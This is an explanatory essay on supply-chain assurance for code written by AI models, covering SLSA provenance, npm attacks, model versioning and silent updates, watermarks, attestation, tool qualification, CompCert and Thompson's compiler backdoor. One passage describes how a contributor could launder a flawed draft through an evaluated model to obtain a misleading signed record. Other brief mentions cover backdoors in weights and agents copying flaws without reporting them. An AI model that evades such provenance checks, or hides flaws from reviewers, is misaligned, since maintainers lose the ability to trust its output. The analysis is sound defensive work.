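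The documentation supports the maintainers. GitHub rates its own attestations at Level 2 and says that projects can reach Level 3 by running the build in a shared, reusable workflow, isolated from the workflow that calls it. Under SLSA's verification procedure, users keep a table of builders and the highest level at which they trust each one, rather than reading the level from the record. SLSA's example includes a builder with a claimed level of 3 that the user trusts only to Level 2. Reports of "valid Level 3 attestations" therefore conflated the validity of a signature, which software can check, with the strength of a build platform, which somebody has to assess separately.

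The maintainers' defense is partly true by definition, though, because a platform that permits tampering through a cache can't meet a standard that forbids it. Users need to know whether their platform meets the standard, and many reports got this wrong even for one of the best-known platforms. The maintainers also concede that Level 3 doesn't cover the misconfigured check that let the attacker in, and that GitHub's route to Level 3 moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

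A stricter policy for accepting records would not have helped much either, because the builder, repository and workflow were the expected ones. Snyk advised projects to let only one named workflow on one branch publish packages. But the attacker took the token from TanStack's release workflow on its main branch, so this rule would have let the original 84 versions through. A better clue was that packages had appeared even though both release runs had failed. The maintainers say an alert for this would have revealed the attack within minutes, although standard SLSA tools do not check for it.

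### When the source itself is malicious

Even a perfectly isolated build would not have prevented a later attack. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how an attacker controlled a package maintainer's account for 105 minutes on September 9, rewrote the project's release workflow so that it could publish unattended, and released a version containing GHAPPIER, a program that installs other malware. The provenance record correctly named the attacker's change as the source. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, described each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key" and found that the attacker had not exploited any flaw in GitHub or npm.

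SLSA does not claim that its build levels prevent this. Version 1.2 has a separate Source Track, which records how a change entered the repository, including whether the project's review rules were in force. A user who required this evidence would have made the attack harder. But the evidence would show only that a review took place, and reviewers can miss problems.

The specification also lists things SLSA doesn't cover. One is code quality, so a high SLSA level doesn't mean that the programmers followed secure practices. Another is the producer's honesty, for which SLSA gives the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. A company like that could build its product on an excellent platform and get accurate records for it.

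A package's SLSA level is also independent of its dependencies, the other packages it uses. SLSA rates each build separately so that a project can reach Level 3 without waiting for all of its dependencies to do so. As a result, a Level 3 package can include code from packages that have no provenance.

In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious package versions, all with valid provenance. GitHub has responded with changes to npm and GitHub Actions, which Ose and Steindler (2026) presented in July in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* that a new version of npm would disable install scripts, which run automatically when someone installs a package. The TanStack malware started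 this way. Disabling install scripts would not have stopped GHAPPIER, which started only when someone launched the infected program.

### Rebuilding the package from source

Users don't have to rely entirely on the original build platform, because another party can build the same source code elsewhere and compare the results. A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give a bit-for-bit identical file. SLSA calls a build "verified reproducible" if two or more independent platforms confirm the result.

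This would have exposed the malware in the TanStack packages. An independent rebuilder would not have used the poisoned cache, so its version would have lacked the added files and had a different hash. Users could also have installed the rebuilder's version instead of the original.

The check depends on the rebuilders being independent of each other. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of three platforms. If those chances are independent, the chance of compromising all three is one in a million. But if all three run the same vulnerable software, one attack may work on all of them, and the chance could be close to 1%.

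Some builds are also hard to reproduce. For example, a build that writes the current time into its output produces a different file on each run, even if nobody has tampered with it. The owner of closed-source software would have to show the code to outside rebuilders or pay for several independent systems of its own.

A matching rebuild shows only that the package corresponds to its source. A rebuild of the GHAPPIER release from the attacker's source would also have contained the malware. Every rebuild would likewise reproduce an honest mistake in the login code.

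### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A build provenance record identifies one exact file but contains no information about the file's quality. Model evaluations have the opposite gap, since a security score measures the quality of a model's code without identifying any file that a user might install.

A signed record showing that Model M wrote the login change would identify a definite file and tell the maintainer which security score to look up. A good score would be some evidence of the change's quality, but the score is a rate, so even with a perfect record of authorship it could not show whether this particular change was secure. The record would also have to be more reliable than a name in a text field. In the TanStack attack, according to Snyk, the attacker labeled a malicious change as the work of Anthropic's model Claude.

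This kind of reasoning works much better for build platforms. One of SLSA's guiding principles is "Trust platforms, verify artifacts". Engineers examine a small number of platforms closely, and software then checks automatically that each package came from one of them. "Verify" means checking a package's origin and build settings, not reading its code. This saves a lot of work, because a platform takes no more effort to assess when it builds more packages.

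A Level 3 platform does well on all four questions about transfer. The claim is that a file was built from certain source code without outside interference, which is a property a file can have. The signed record connects the file to the platform. The isolation rules apply to ordinary builds as well as test builds, and they cover every build rather than a percentage of them. The assurance about the platform therefore transfers to the package if the claim is only about how the package was built. In the TanStack case, the assurance failed because the platform lacked the isolation that many people assumed it had.

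It isn't enough to take the same approach to M, evaluating it thoroughly once and afterwards checking only that each piece of code came from it, because a prompt determines far less of the result than source code does. A build should carry the source code into the package and add nothing, so what reviewers learned about the source remains true of the package if the compiler translates it correctly. A request for a login form, by contrast, leaves nearly every decision open. In the Bochum study, the same prompt could therefore lead to both secure and insecure programs, and nobody could have told from the prompt which kind they would get.

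This also limits what a user can do with a record of origin. A reviewer can trace a package back to its source code and look for flaws there. But the provenance of M's code leads back to a request that may be one sentence long, so the reviewer can only look for flaws in the code itself.

SLSA draws a similar boundary. It defines source as material that people directly wrote or reviewed, and does not trace provenance back any further. Once a person has reviewed M's forty lines, they count as source like any other code. M writes them before the build begins, so even the best build record covers only what happens to them afterwards.

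A reproducible build should give the same file every time, so a different file means something has gone wrong. A language model usually calculates probabilities for what comes next and chooses partly at random, so a second request to M will probably produce different code. That difference is not a sign of tampering, since both versions may be acceptable or both may be flawed.

A person with M's weights might, however, get identical code by fixing the random choices and recreating the same software and hardware. This could help to show that M wrote the change and that nobody edited it. But like a rebuild, it would reproduce any flaws, so the maintainer would still have to find out whether the code was secure.

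The analogy is closer for outside interference. TanStack's source code and release workflow were intact, but the build loaded something from its surroundings that changed the result. Coding agents can be influenced in a similar way, as the Zurich experiment showed with insecure code elsewhere in the project. A build platform can deal with this by blocking everything that isn't a requested input. An agent has to read the surrounding project to do its work, so it can't be isolated in the same way.

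The closest equivalent to an independent rebuild would be to have a second model write the login code from the same specification, then run both programs on the same inputs. If one program accepts an expired session and the other rejects it, the maintainer has found a problem. Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence, because different models can make the same mistake, as they did with log injection in the Bochum tests.

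## Which model made this? Linking an evaluation to an artifact

A build record can trace a package back to its source code, but it can't show which model wrote that code. The maintainer can use M's security score as evidence about the login change only if the model that answered the contributor is the version the testers evaluated, and that model wrote the forty lines.

### From the evaluation to the served model

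For ordinary software, it is easy to check whether a security audit covered a particular copy of a program. The audit report can include the hash of the audited program, and anyone with a copy can compute its hash and compare the two. Someone who uses a hosted model has no file to hash. They send a request to a model name, and the provider decides which weights, instructions and filters handle it.

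Ristea and Mavroudis, who distinguish bound claims from unbound ones, set out what a name needs before a claim can be bound to it. They call a reference stable if everyone who uses it, within a stated period and group of users, reaches the same configuration. If *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that identifier *i* leads to in circumstances *c*, then *i* is stable over a range of circumstances *C* when there is a single configuration *s* such that

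*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

A safety claim is bound if its identifier meets this condition and leads to an actual system.

A kind of name can be stable enough for one purpose but not for another. In Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch name such as "main" moves with every new change. A tag such as "v1.4" is supposed to stay where it is, but someone can move it. A commit hash can't move, because Git computes it from the content.

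Most model names work like branches in version control, staying the same while the version they refer to changes. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Because the name didn't change, users couldn't tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. Changes outside the model can also affect its output. According to tianpan.co's *Silent Quantization* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that three changes had made the output of Claude Code, its coding agent, worse for weeks. The company had not announced any of them as a change of model.

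Some providers also offer dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which are meant to stay fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether they do, using a code called system_fingerprint that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, four of them dated. They always sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account, so any variation had to come from OpenAI.

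No model name had a stable fingerprint. The most stable, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. The undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes.

These figures don't show that the models' behavior changed that often. OpenAI has not publicly documented exactly what the code depends on, and moving to different hardware might change it but hardly affect the answers. The codes did contain some information, since two of the dated versions shared no codes with any other name in the test. But a user can't tell from the code whether a change was important, so the code can't link a safety claim to a specific configuration. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer developer interface leaves it out.

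### Two audits of the public record

A chain of custody, in this context, is a documented connection from the version that testers evaluated to the version that answers users. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for one at nine model developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They use "silent update" for a change that affects how a system behaves but that the provider doesn't disclose and tie to a specific version and date. Their results show where the chain breaks:

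| What the developer makes public | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
| A safety report that gives the fixed name of the version tested | 1 |
| A way to trace an answer back to the evaluation of the version that gave it | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not connect these names to the ones developers use when they pay for access, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest to making this connection. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, though some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Even with Anthropic, outsiders have to take the provider's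 word for the model name returned with an answer, because they cannot confirm which weights, instructions and filters produced it.

The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply by default. They also studied seven hosting companies, only one of which disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Precision can affect a model's answers.

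*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reached the same conclusion about seven developers and six hosting companies. It found no complete chain of custody in any provider's public documentation. In small experiments, it also found that model behavior varied over time and with the language of the request and the service running the model. The two audits use the same terms and similar methods, and they may share authors or data, so it's safer to count them as one finding.

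Neither audit shows that providers serve a different version from the one they tested. A provider may serve exactly the version in its safety report, but outsiders have to trust that it does. Abraham and Bucknall's scores also come from one rater, though the other author checked the evidence for them.

Outsiders can test a model's behavior instead. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a method that uses eight chosen questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. Such methods are better at detecting that a provider has swapped one model for another than at detecting a small change within one model. They also need access to the running service, so the maintainer can't apply them to a finished piece of code. Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

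Asking the model for an explanation is no substitute. The LessWrong post *the name is not the model* compared two routes to a model with the same name. On one route, about a tenth of the refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the model's logged instructions, while on the other, none did. The post could not establish whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden part of the service had added it.

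### What a signature on the weights adds

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes the first link much easier to establish. An evaluator can sign a statement containing the results and the hash of the weights file, and users can check that their own copy has the same hash. Replicate, one of the hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied, identifies each version it runs by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Each hash refers to a single version, though a customer who doesn't have the file still relies on Replicate to run the version it names.

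*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that a model must pass before a company uses it. The checkpoint would verify signed statements about the model's training data and code, in the in-toto format that npm uses for packages. It would also check an inventory, in another format, that covers security scans and basic tests. The statements and the inventory would both contain the hash of the model file, so nobody could reuse them for a different model. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

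A valid signature would not mean the model is safe. Tan and colleagues point out that checking a file's integrity can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a rare input sets off. It also can't confirm how the developer trained the model. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that nobody can repeat a training run and get an identical file, so the independent rebuilds that can expose a tampered package don't work for weights.

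The signature also covers only the weights file. The login code contains neither M's weights nor their hash, and nobody can work out from its forty lines which weights file produced it. Even if the contributor ran the signed weights, the signature doesn't cover the instructions and settings used. If M is a hosted model, the contributor never had the weights file and so couldn't have checked it.

### Records of who wrote the code

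To establish the second link, the maintainer needs a record about the code itself. The simplest is a disclosure tag, a line added to a change's description to disclose that a model helped write it. The Linux kernel project stopped asking for the model's name in July and has since decided to drop its tag. The maintainers agreed on this at a meeting in Prague on October 8, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), and the tag no longer appears in the current kernel guidance.

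Contributors write the tag themselves, so they can leave it out or put anything in it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 recent changes to the kernel had the tag, while developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. If 40% of the changes had involved AI, a third of those without a tag would have involved it. On the kernel mailing list, one developer argued that the project couldn't enforce the rule, because people can deny having used a model and nobody can prove otherwise.

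Other people can also remove a tag. Corbet (2026), who circulated the July revision for comment, noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting changes. A tag that stays becomes misleading if a person later rewrites most of the code, because editing the code doesn't change the tag.

The maintainers still want to know how contributors made their changes. A report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, says the maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, rather than in the permanent change history. Reviewers would see it when it matters most, but someone investigating a flaw two years later would have to find the old message.

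A signed authorship record is harder for outsiders to fake. Git lets contributors sign their changes, but that signature only identifies whoever holds the key, and a person can sign code from any model. A more useful record would come from the coding tool or the model's provider, which would sign a statement containing the model's name and a hash of the code when the model returned it. If the provider holds the key, a contributor can't forge the statement, though the provider could still name the wrong model. If the key is on the contributor's computer, the contributor can sign whatever they like. In either case, the contributor can leave out the record.

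Even a small edit changes the hash, so the signed statement then describes an earlier draft. The statement is still useful if the contributor keeps that draft, because the maintainer can compare the draft with the final version.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the output itself. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, one at a time. In a common design, the provider's software uses a secret key at each step to mark half of the possible tokens as favored. Favored tokens then appear slightly more often than they otherwise would, and someone with the key can count them later.

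Suppose the forty lines contain 400 tokens. Without a watermark, about 200 would be favored by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If the model chose favored tokens 60% of the time, there would be about 240, which is four standard deviations above the average without a watermark. Chance would produce a count that high in about one of 30,000 files. If a person then replaced half of the tokens, the expected count would fall to about 220, two standard deviations above that average. About one in 44 files without a watermark would score at least as high.

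A watermark survives light editing but not a thorough rewrite. It is also weaker in code than in prose, because the rules of a programming language often leave only one sensible next token. A contributor can't simply leave the watermark out, but can choose a model that doesn't add one. Someone who works out the pattern could imitate it. A watermark also can't show which version of a model produced the code unless the provider uses a different key for each version.

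Ristea and Mavroudis describe another kind of watermark, which a developer trains into a model so that it responds in a recognizable way to certain inputs. These watermarks help the developer detect a stolen copy of the model, but they don't identify the author of a piece of code.

The strongest record would be a hardware-attested response. The provider would run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. When the model starts, the hardware produces a report that ties a signing key to the exact weights and settings. The key then signs every answer. A maintainer could check that an answer came from a particular configuration without seeing the weights. If an evaluator had tested the same configuration, the record would also establish the first link.

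According to Ristea and Mavroudis, this kind of attestation would expose both routine updates and deliberate attempts to hide a change. It would not protect users from a provider that controls the whole attestation system. It would also be expensive, and the infrastructure to manage the keys for commercial AI services doesn't exist yet. The signature on an attested answer, like any other signature, stops matching when somebody edits the code, and a contributor can choose not to pass it on.

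### A draft by one model, labeled with another

Suppose the contributor asked Model N, a cheap model that nobody has evaluated, to write the login change. N's code works, but it accepts expired sessions. The contributor then asked M to tidy the code. M renamed some variables, split a long function in two and added comments, but left the session check unchanged. The contributor labeled the result "written by Model M", and may believe it, since M returned all forty lines.

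M's security score comes from a test in which M wrote code from a description. The score doesn't measure how often M notices a flaw while tidying someone else's code. The Zurich experiment gives little reason for optimism, because its agents often copied flaws from existing code and rarely mentioned them unprompted.

Whether the maintainer could discover N's part depends on the record:

| Record | What it would contain | Would it reveal N? |
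|---|---|---|
| Disclosure tag | M's name | No |
| Contributor's signature on the change | Proof that the contributor's key signed it | No |
| Watermark | Perhaps M's pattern in the passages it rewrote, and N's in the rest | Only if N adds a watermark and someone with the key checks for it |
| Attested answer from M | Proof that M returned these forty lines | No |
| Attested answer from M, including the request | The draft that the contributor gave to M | It would show that M started from existing code, but not who wrote it |
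| Signed records from both providers | N's draft and M's edited version | Yes, if the contributor submits both |

An attested answer without the request could make matters worse, because it would be real cryptographic evidence for a misleading label. Instead of having M tidy N's code, the contributor could ask M to repeat it word for word, and the hardware would sign the result.

Including the request would expose this trick, but the contributor could instead describe N's solution in ordinary language, including how it handles sessions, and ask M to write the code from that description. M would then have chosen every token, even though the decision that caused the flaw was N's. No record of M's work could rule this out, because none would show what the contributor did before contacting M.

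A more specific tag would help when contributors are honest. In the kernel discussion, Brauner (2026) quotes a suggestion to note what the model did, such as "cleanup logic" or "generate some test cases". If this label had said that M only cleaned up the code, the maintainer would have known to ask who wrote the first version. Even an honest answer might not lead to an evaluation, though. Chehab (2026) quotes the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o, who pointed out that some contributors may be using unreleased models whose names are not public.

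An artifact can have mixed authorship without anyone intending to mislead. When Claude Fable 5 launched, a less capable model answered some of its queries, so a long coding session under one name could include work by both. People also edit what models write, and can remove or add flaws.

If the contributor does provide N's draft, the maintainer can compare it with the final version line by line. The session check would be the same in both except for the variable names. M's score is no evidence about that check, so the maintainer should test it as carefully as any other code from an unknown author.

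## Compilers and code generators: when a trusted tool replaces checking its output

After someone has reviewed a program's source code, a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor, which hardly anyone reads. If trust in a compiler can replace checking its output, trust in Model M might replace checking what the model produces. Aviation has detailed rules on when a tool deserves this kind of trust.

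### The rule for aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that sets objectives for each stage of development, such as checking source code against the design. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools they use. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration recognizes both as an acceptable way to meet its software rules, though not the only one.

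Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. To qualify it, they gather evidence that they can rely on the tool for that step in a specific aircraft system. If they verify the output independently of the tool, they don't need to qualify the tool, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). Most projects don't qualify their compilers because they test the compiled program anyway.

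The evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and levels B to D are for less severe consequences. The combination gives a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
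| Criterion 2: miss an error, when developers also rely on the tool to cut back other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, with no effect on other steps | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Engineers can draw the logic of a flight-control system as diagrams and use a code generator to turn them into source code. If the software is level A and nobody reviews the code against the diagrams, the checking shifts to the generator, which needs TQL-1 and must meet 76 objectives. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, says that testing a tool at the strictest levels approaches the rigor required for level A software itself. A tool that only looks for errors usually needs TQL-5, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence of how its makers developed it.

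Qualifying a tool doesn't prove that every output is correct. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a tool that checks programs for errors, lists what DO-330 would require before aviation developers could rely on that tool. They would need a specification of its intended behavior and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and controls to ensure that everyone uses the qualified version. They also have to use a qualified tool in the way its qualification covers. Whether an assurance about M transfers to its code depends on the same things, including which version wrote the code and under what conditions.

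### A compiler with a proof

A mathematical proof can give a stronger assurance. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of the programming language C into instructions for the PowerPC processor. Coq, a proof-checking program, has verified each step of a proof that CompCert preserves the behavior of the programs it translates.

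Let *S* be a source program, *C* the compiled code and *B* a behavior, meaning what the program reads and writes as it runs and whether it ever finishes. The notation *S* ⇓ *B* means that *S* runs with behavior *B*. Leroy's theorem is that, for every *S*, *C* and *B* ∉ Wrong,

if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* ⇓ *B*, then *C* ⇓ *B*

Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) means the compiler accepted *S* and returned *C*. Wrong is the set of behaviors in which a program attempts an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array.

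The theorem holds for every source program and every successful compilation, so users don't have to ask whether their program resembles the ones tested or how often compilation introduces errors. But the compiler may reject a program. Leroy notes that even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so people still have to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they need.

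The theorem gives no guarantee for a source program that reads past the end of an array. It also doesn't correct mistakes in the source, so if login code written in C accepts expired sessions, the compiled code will too. But if someone has proved that the source code meets a specification of its behavior, the compiled code meets it as well.

Leroy lists what users still have to trust:

- the formal definitions of what the C source and the PowerPC instructions mean
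- the parts of CompCert without a proof, which read the source text and assemble the final file
- the software that turned the proved compiler into a program people can run
- Coq itself

He considered Coq the least worrying item and the definitions perhaps the most delicate, because people have to judge whether the definitions match the language standards and how programmers use C in practice.

The proof took about three person-years, and roughly three-quarters of the project's 42,000 lines of Coq are proof rather than compiler. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran 12% slower than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at a common optimization setting.

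### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly.

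Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and several were routinely used for safety-critical systems. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 was treated as greater than 255.

CompCert's bugs were all outside the proof. Six made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unproved part that reads the source. Two more came from the formal definition of the PowerPC instructions, which left out a limit on the size of a number. In those cases the assembler, which turns the instructions into a file, rejected CompCert's output, so the user got an error instead of a faulty program.

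Csmith found bugs in the optimization stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, the team had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could no longer find a case where its development version produced wrong code. The proof had worked for the parts of the compiler it covered, and the errors Csmith did find in CompCert were in two of the places on Leroy's list.

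Ordinary compilers are also very reliable, even without a proof. In a test with a million random programs, GCC 4.5.0 had a wrong-code rate of 0.0054%, or about one in 18,500, and LLVM 2.8, another common compiler, had a rate of 0.0002%. These rates are lower than they would have been if developers hadn't already fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found. But the programs were deliberately unusual, so ordinary code probably triggers fewer errors. In Veracode's October tests of AI-written code, 38% of the programs failed, though those tests checked for security flaws, and avoiding these is a different task from translating a program.

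A new version of a compiler can be much worse than the last. LLVM's wrong-code rate rose from 0.9% in version 2.3 to 7.5% in version 2.4, then fell to 0.2% in version 2.5. An assurance about one version therefore doesn't automatically apply to the next, which is why aviation developers have to control which version they use.

### Checking each translation

Engineers can get a guarantee as strong as CompCert's without proving anything about the compiler. In translation validation, a separate program called a validator compares each piece of compiled code with its source and accepts it only if it can establish that the behavior is the same. The proof is then about the validator:

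if Validate(*S*, *C*) = true, then *C* preserves the behavior of *S*

No validator can decide every case, so it has to reject any code it can't confirm is correct, including some that is. But if someone proves that the validator never accepts a wrong translation, users can run any compiler and keep only the code the validator accepts. Leroy shows that this combination meets the same definition of a verified compiler.

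CompCert uses this method for one of its steps. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage locations for the values in use, so a compiler must decide which values can share one. Finding a good arrangement is difficult, but checking one for clashes is easy. Leroy therefore proved the checker correct and left the search unproved. If the checker finds a clash, compilation stops.

Alternatively, the compiler can supply a proof with each piece of code, for example that the code never accesses memory it shouldn't. The user runs a small checker on the proof and doesn't have to trust whoever produced the code.

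### When the compiler adds something

A proof about a compiler's source code leaves a gap, because the compiler people run is itself a compiled program. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) used the example of a login program to show how an attacker could exploit this gap.

Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a C compiler to insert a secret password into the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations into any new copy of itself that it compiled. He built this compiler once, installed it and removed the alterations from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but every compiler built with the altered one would still contain both alterations.

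Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reviewing the source wouldn't reveal his password. Rebuilding the software elsewhere would have exposed the TanStack malware, but it wouldn't reveal the password if every rebuilder used the same altered compiler. An altered compiler could also corrupt CompCert when someone builds it.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defense that uses a second compiler. Suppose *A* is the compiler under suspicion, *s* is its published source code and *T* is an unrelated compiler. The test has four steps:

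1. Compile *s* with *A*, and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. This establishes that *A* can reproduce itself, but an altered compiler can do that too.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *X*.
3. Compile *s* with *X* to get another compiler, *Y*.
4. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

*X* will usually be a different file from *A*, because *T* translates programs in its own way. But if *A* is unaltered, both come from the same source and should behave the same, so they should produce identical files when they compile *s*. If *A* contains Thompson's alterations and *T* doesn't add them to *X*, those files will differ.

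*T* can be a poor compiler and can even alter what it compiles, as long as it doesn't insert the same alterations as *A*. If *Y* and *A* match, *s* accurately represents *A*. Somebody still has to read *s* to find out whether *A* does anything harmful.

M's code is easier to inspect than a compiled program because M writes source code, which the maintainer can read. Thompson's password was hard to find because it existed only in machine code.

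### Why a language model doesn't fit tool qualification

If M wrote level A software from diagrams and nobody reviewed its code, M would need TQL-1, just like an ordinary code generator. Developers would struggle even to write the document specifying what the tool should do. They can define which code an ordinary generator should produce for each symbol in a diagram, but they can't do this for every request someone might type in English. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledged in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities that it may be difficult to write requirements that fully describe the behavior of systems that learn from data.

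Variable output is another obstacle. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argues in the presentation *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results are probabilistic and lack the predictability expected for qualification.

Models also change quickly. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that developers would have to qualify each new version, which is slow and expensive. Conventional tools have this problem too, and *ESBMC* describes an acute tension between DO-330 and the frequent releases of a research tool. When developers change a tool, DO-330 requires them to analyze the impact of the change, which may show that much of the old evidence still holds. This analysis is much harder for a retrained model, because training can change all its weights and nobody can predict which behaviors will stay the same.

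### What safety engineers do instead

EASA applies the existing principle to AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants them to qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk. Charrier takes a firmer position in his slides, writing that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes.

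DO-178C allows engineers to automate some of the checking. According to Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, they can verify an unqualified tool's output by combining reviews, analyses and other automated tools, as long as these together satisfy every objective for that output.

People are not fully reliable checkers either. EASA warns that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person has a realistic role and suitable training. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) also warns of the opposite problem, where engineers reject useful tools without good reason.

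Tan proposes choosing a suitable check for each step of the work, and demonstrates this by analyzing part of an aircraft wing in 17 steps. An AI wrote the program that defined the part's shape. The program had to pass 23 automatic checks before Tan used it, and it passed on the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. The results looked favorable, but the calculations failed a test of numerical accuracy that Tan had set beforehand, so the results went to an engineer for a decision instead of counting as a pass. Tan ran only this one demonstration, so it shows how the method works but not how often it would catch errors.

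In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant for the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. A coding agent usually determines when to run a check, but here developers could also run the checking tool themselves on any code. In a two-week pilot, the nine developers reported using the checking tool more than the tools for generating and editing code.

The checker only matched patterns in the text. Generated C code scored better than the engineers' own production code, but Zinovyeva and colleagues concluded that this reflected the checker's scoring rules rather than better code. They recommend established checking tools for production use.

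New standards may eventually provide a way to qualify AI tools. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying such tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026. Tan describes that standard as a process for developing machine-learning components, so it may not address models that write ordinary code.

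### Which obstacles could be removed

Changes in model versions are a practical problem. A company can avoid them by downloading a model's weights and using the same version for the life of a project, although it will miss later improvements.

Variable output is also mostly a practical problem, since a company that runs M itself may be able to make its answers repeatable. Repeatability has limited value, though, because a small change in the request could still lead to different code. A guarantee also doesn't always require repeatable output. CompCert's search for a way to share registers could give a different answer on each run, and every answer that passed the proved checker would still be safe.

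The lack of a specification is partly a problem of principle. CompCert's theorem relates two programs with exact meanings, but a request for a login form has no exact meaning, so no proof can establish that M's code does what the person had in mind. The same is true of a human programmer's code. But a correct answer is exactly defined if someone asks M to translate a program into another language or to write code for a formal specification.

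Current models sometimes fail even at such tasks, so nobody could prove that they always succeed. Engineers can instead prove that a checker never accepts a wrong answer, then use only the code that it accepts. Leroy's argument about validators applies to code from any source, even a model that someone has tampered with. The assurance comes from the checker, and M's quality affects only how often the checker accepts its code.

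For the login change, the maintainer could turn "no visitor can log in without a valid password" into a formal property and use a tool to try to prove that the forty lines satisfy it. The maintainer would still have to choose the right property. Tan points out that a checker can be sound while its rules miss part of the real requirement. If the property doesn't mention expired sessions, code that accepts them could pass, and the proof would still be correct.

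## Licensed training data and the copyright status of an output

Even if the maintainer can prove that nobody logs in without a valid password, the forty lines might be a copy of somebody else's code. The owner could then ask the project to remove or pay for them. The label on the change, "was trained only on licensed data", which refers to Model M, seems to deal with this.

Some developers have a certificate to support their claim that they trained on licensed data. Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI because it defended training on copyrighted work without permission as "fair use", an exception in US copyright law. In January 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies developers who get permission.

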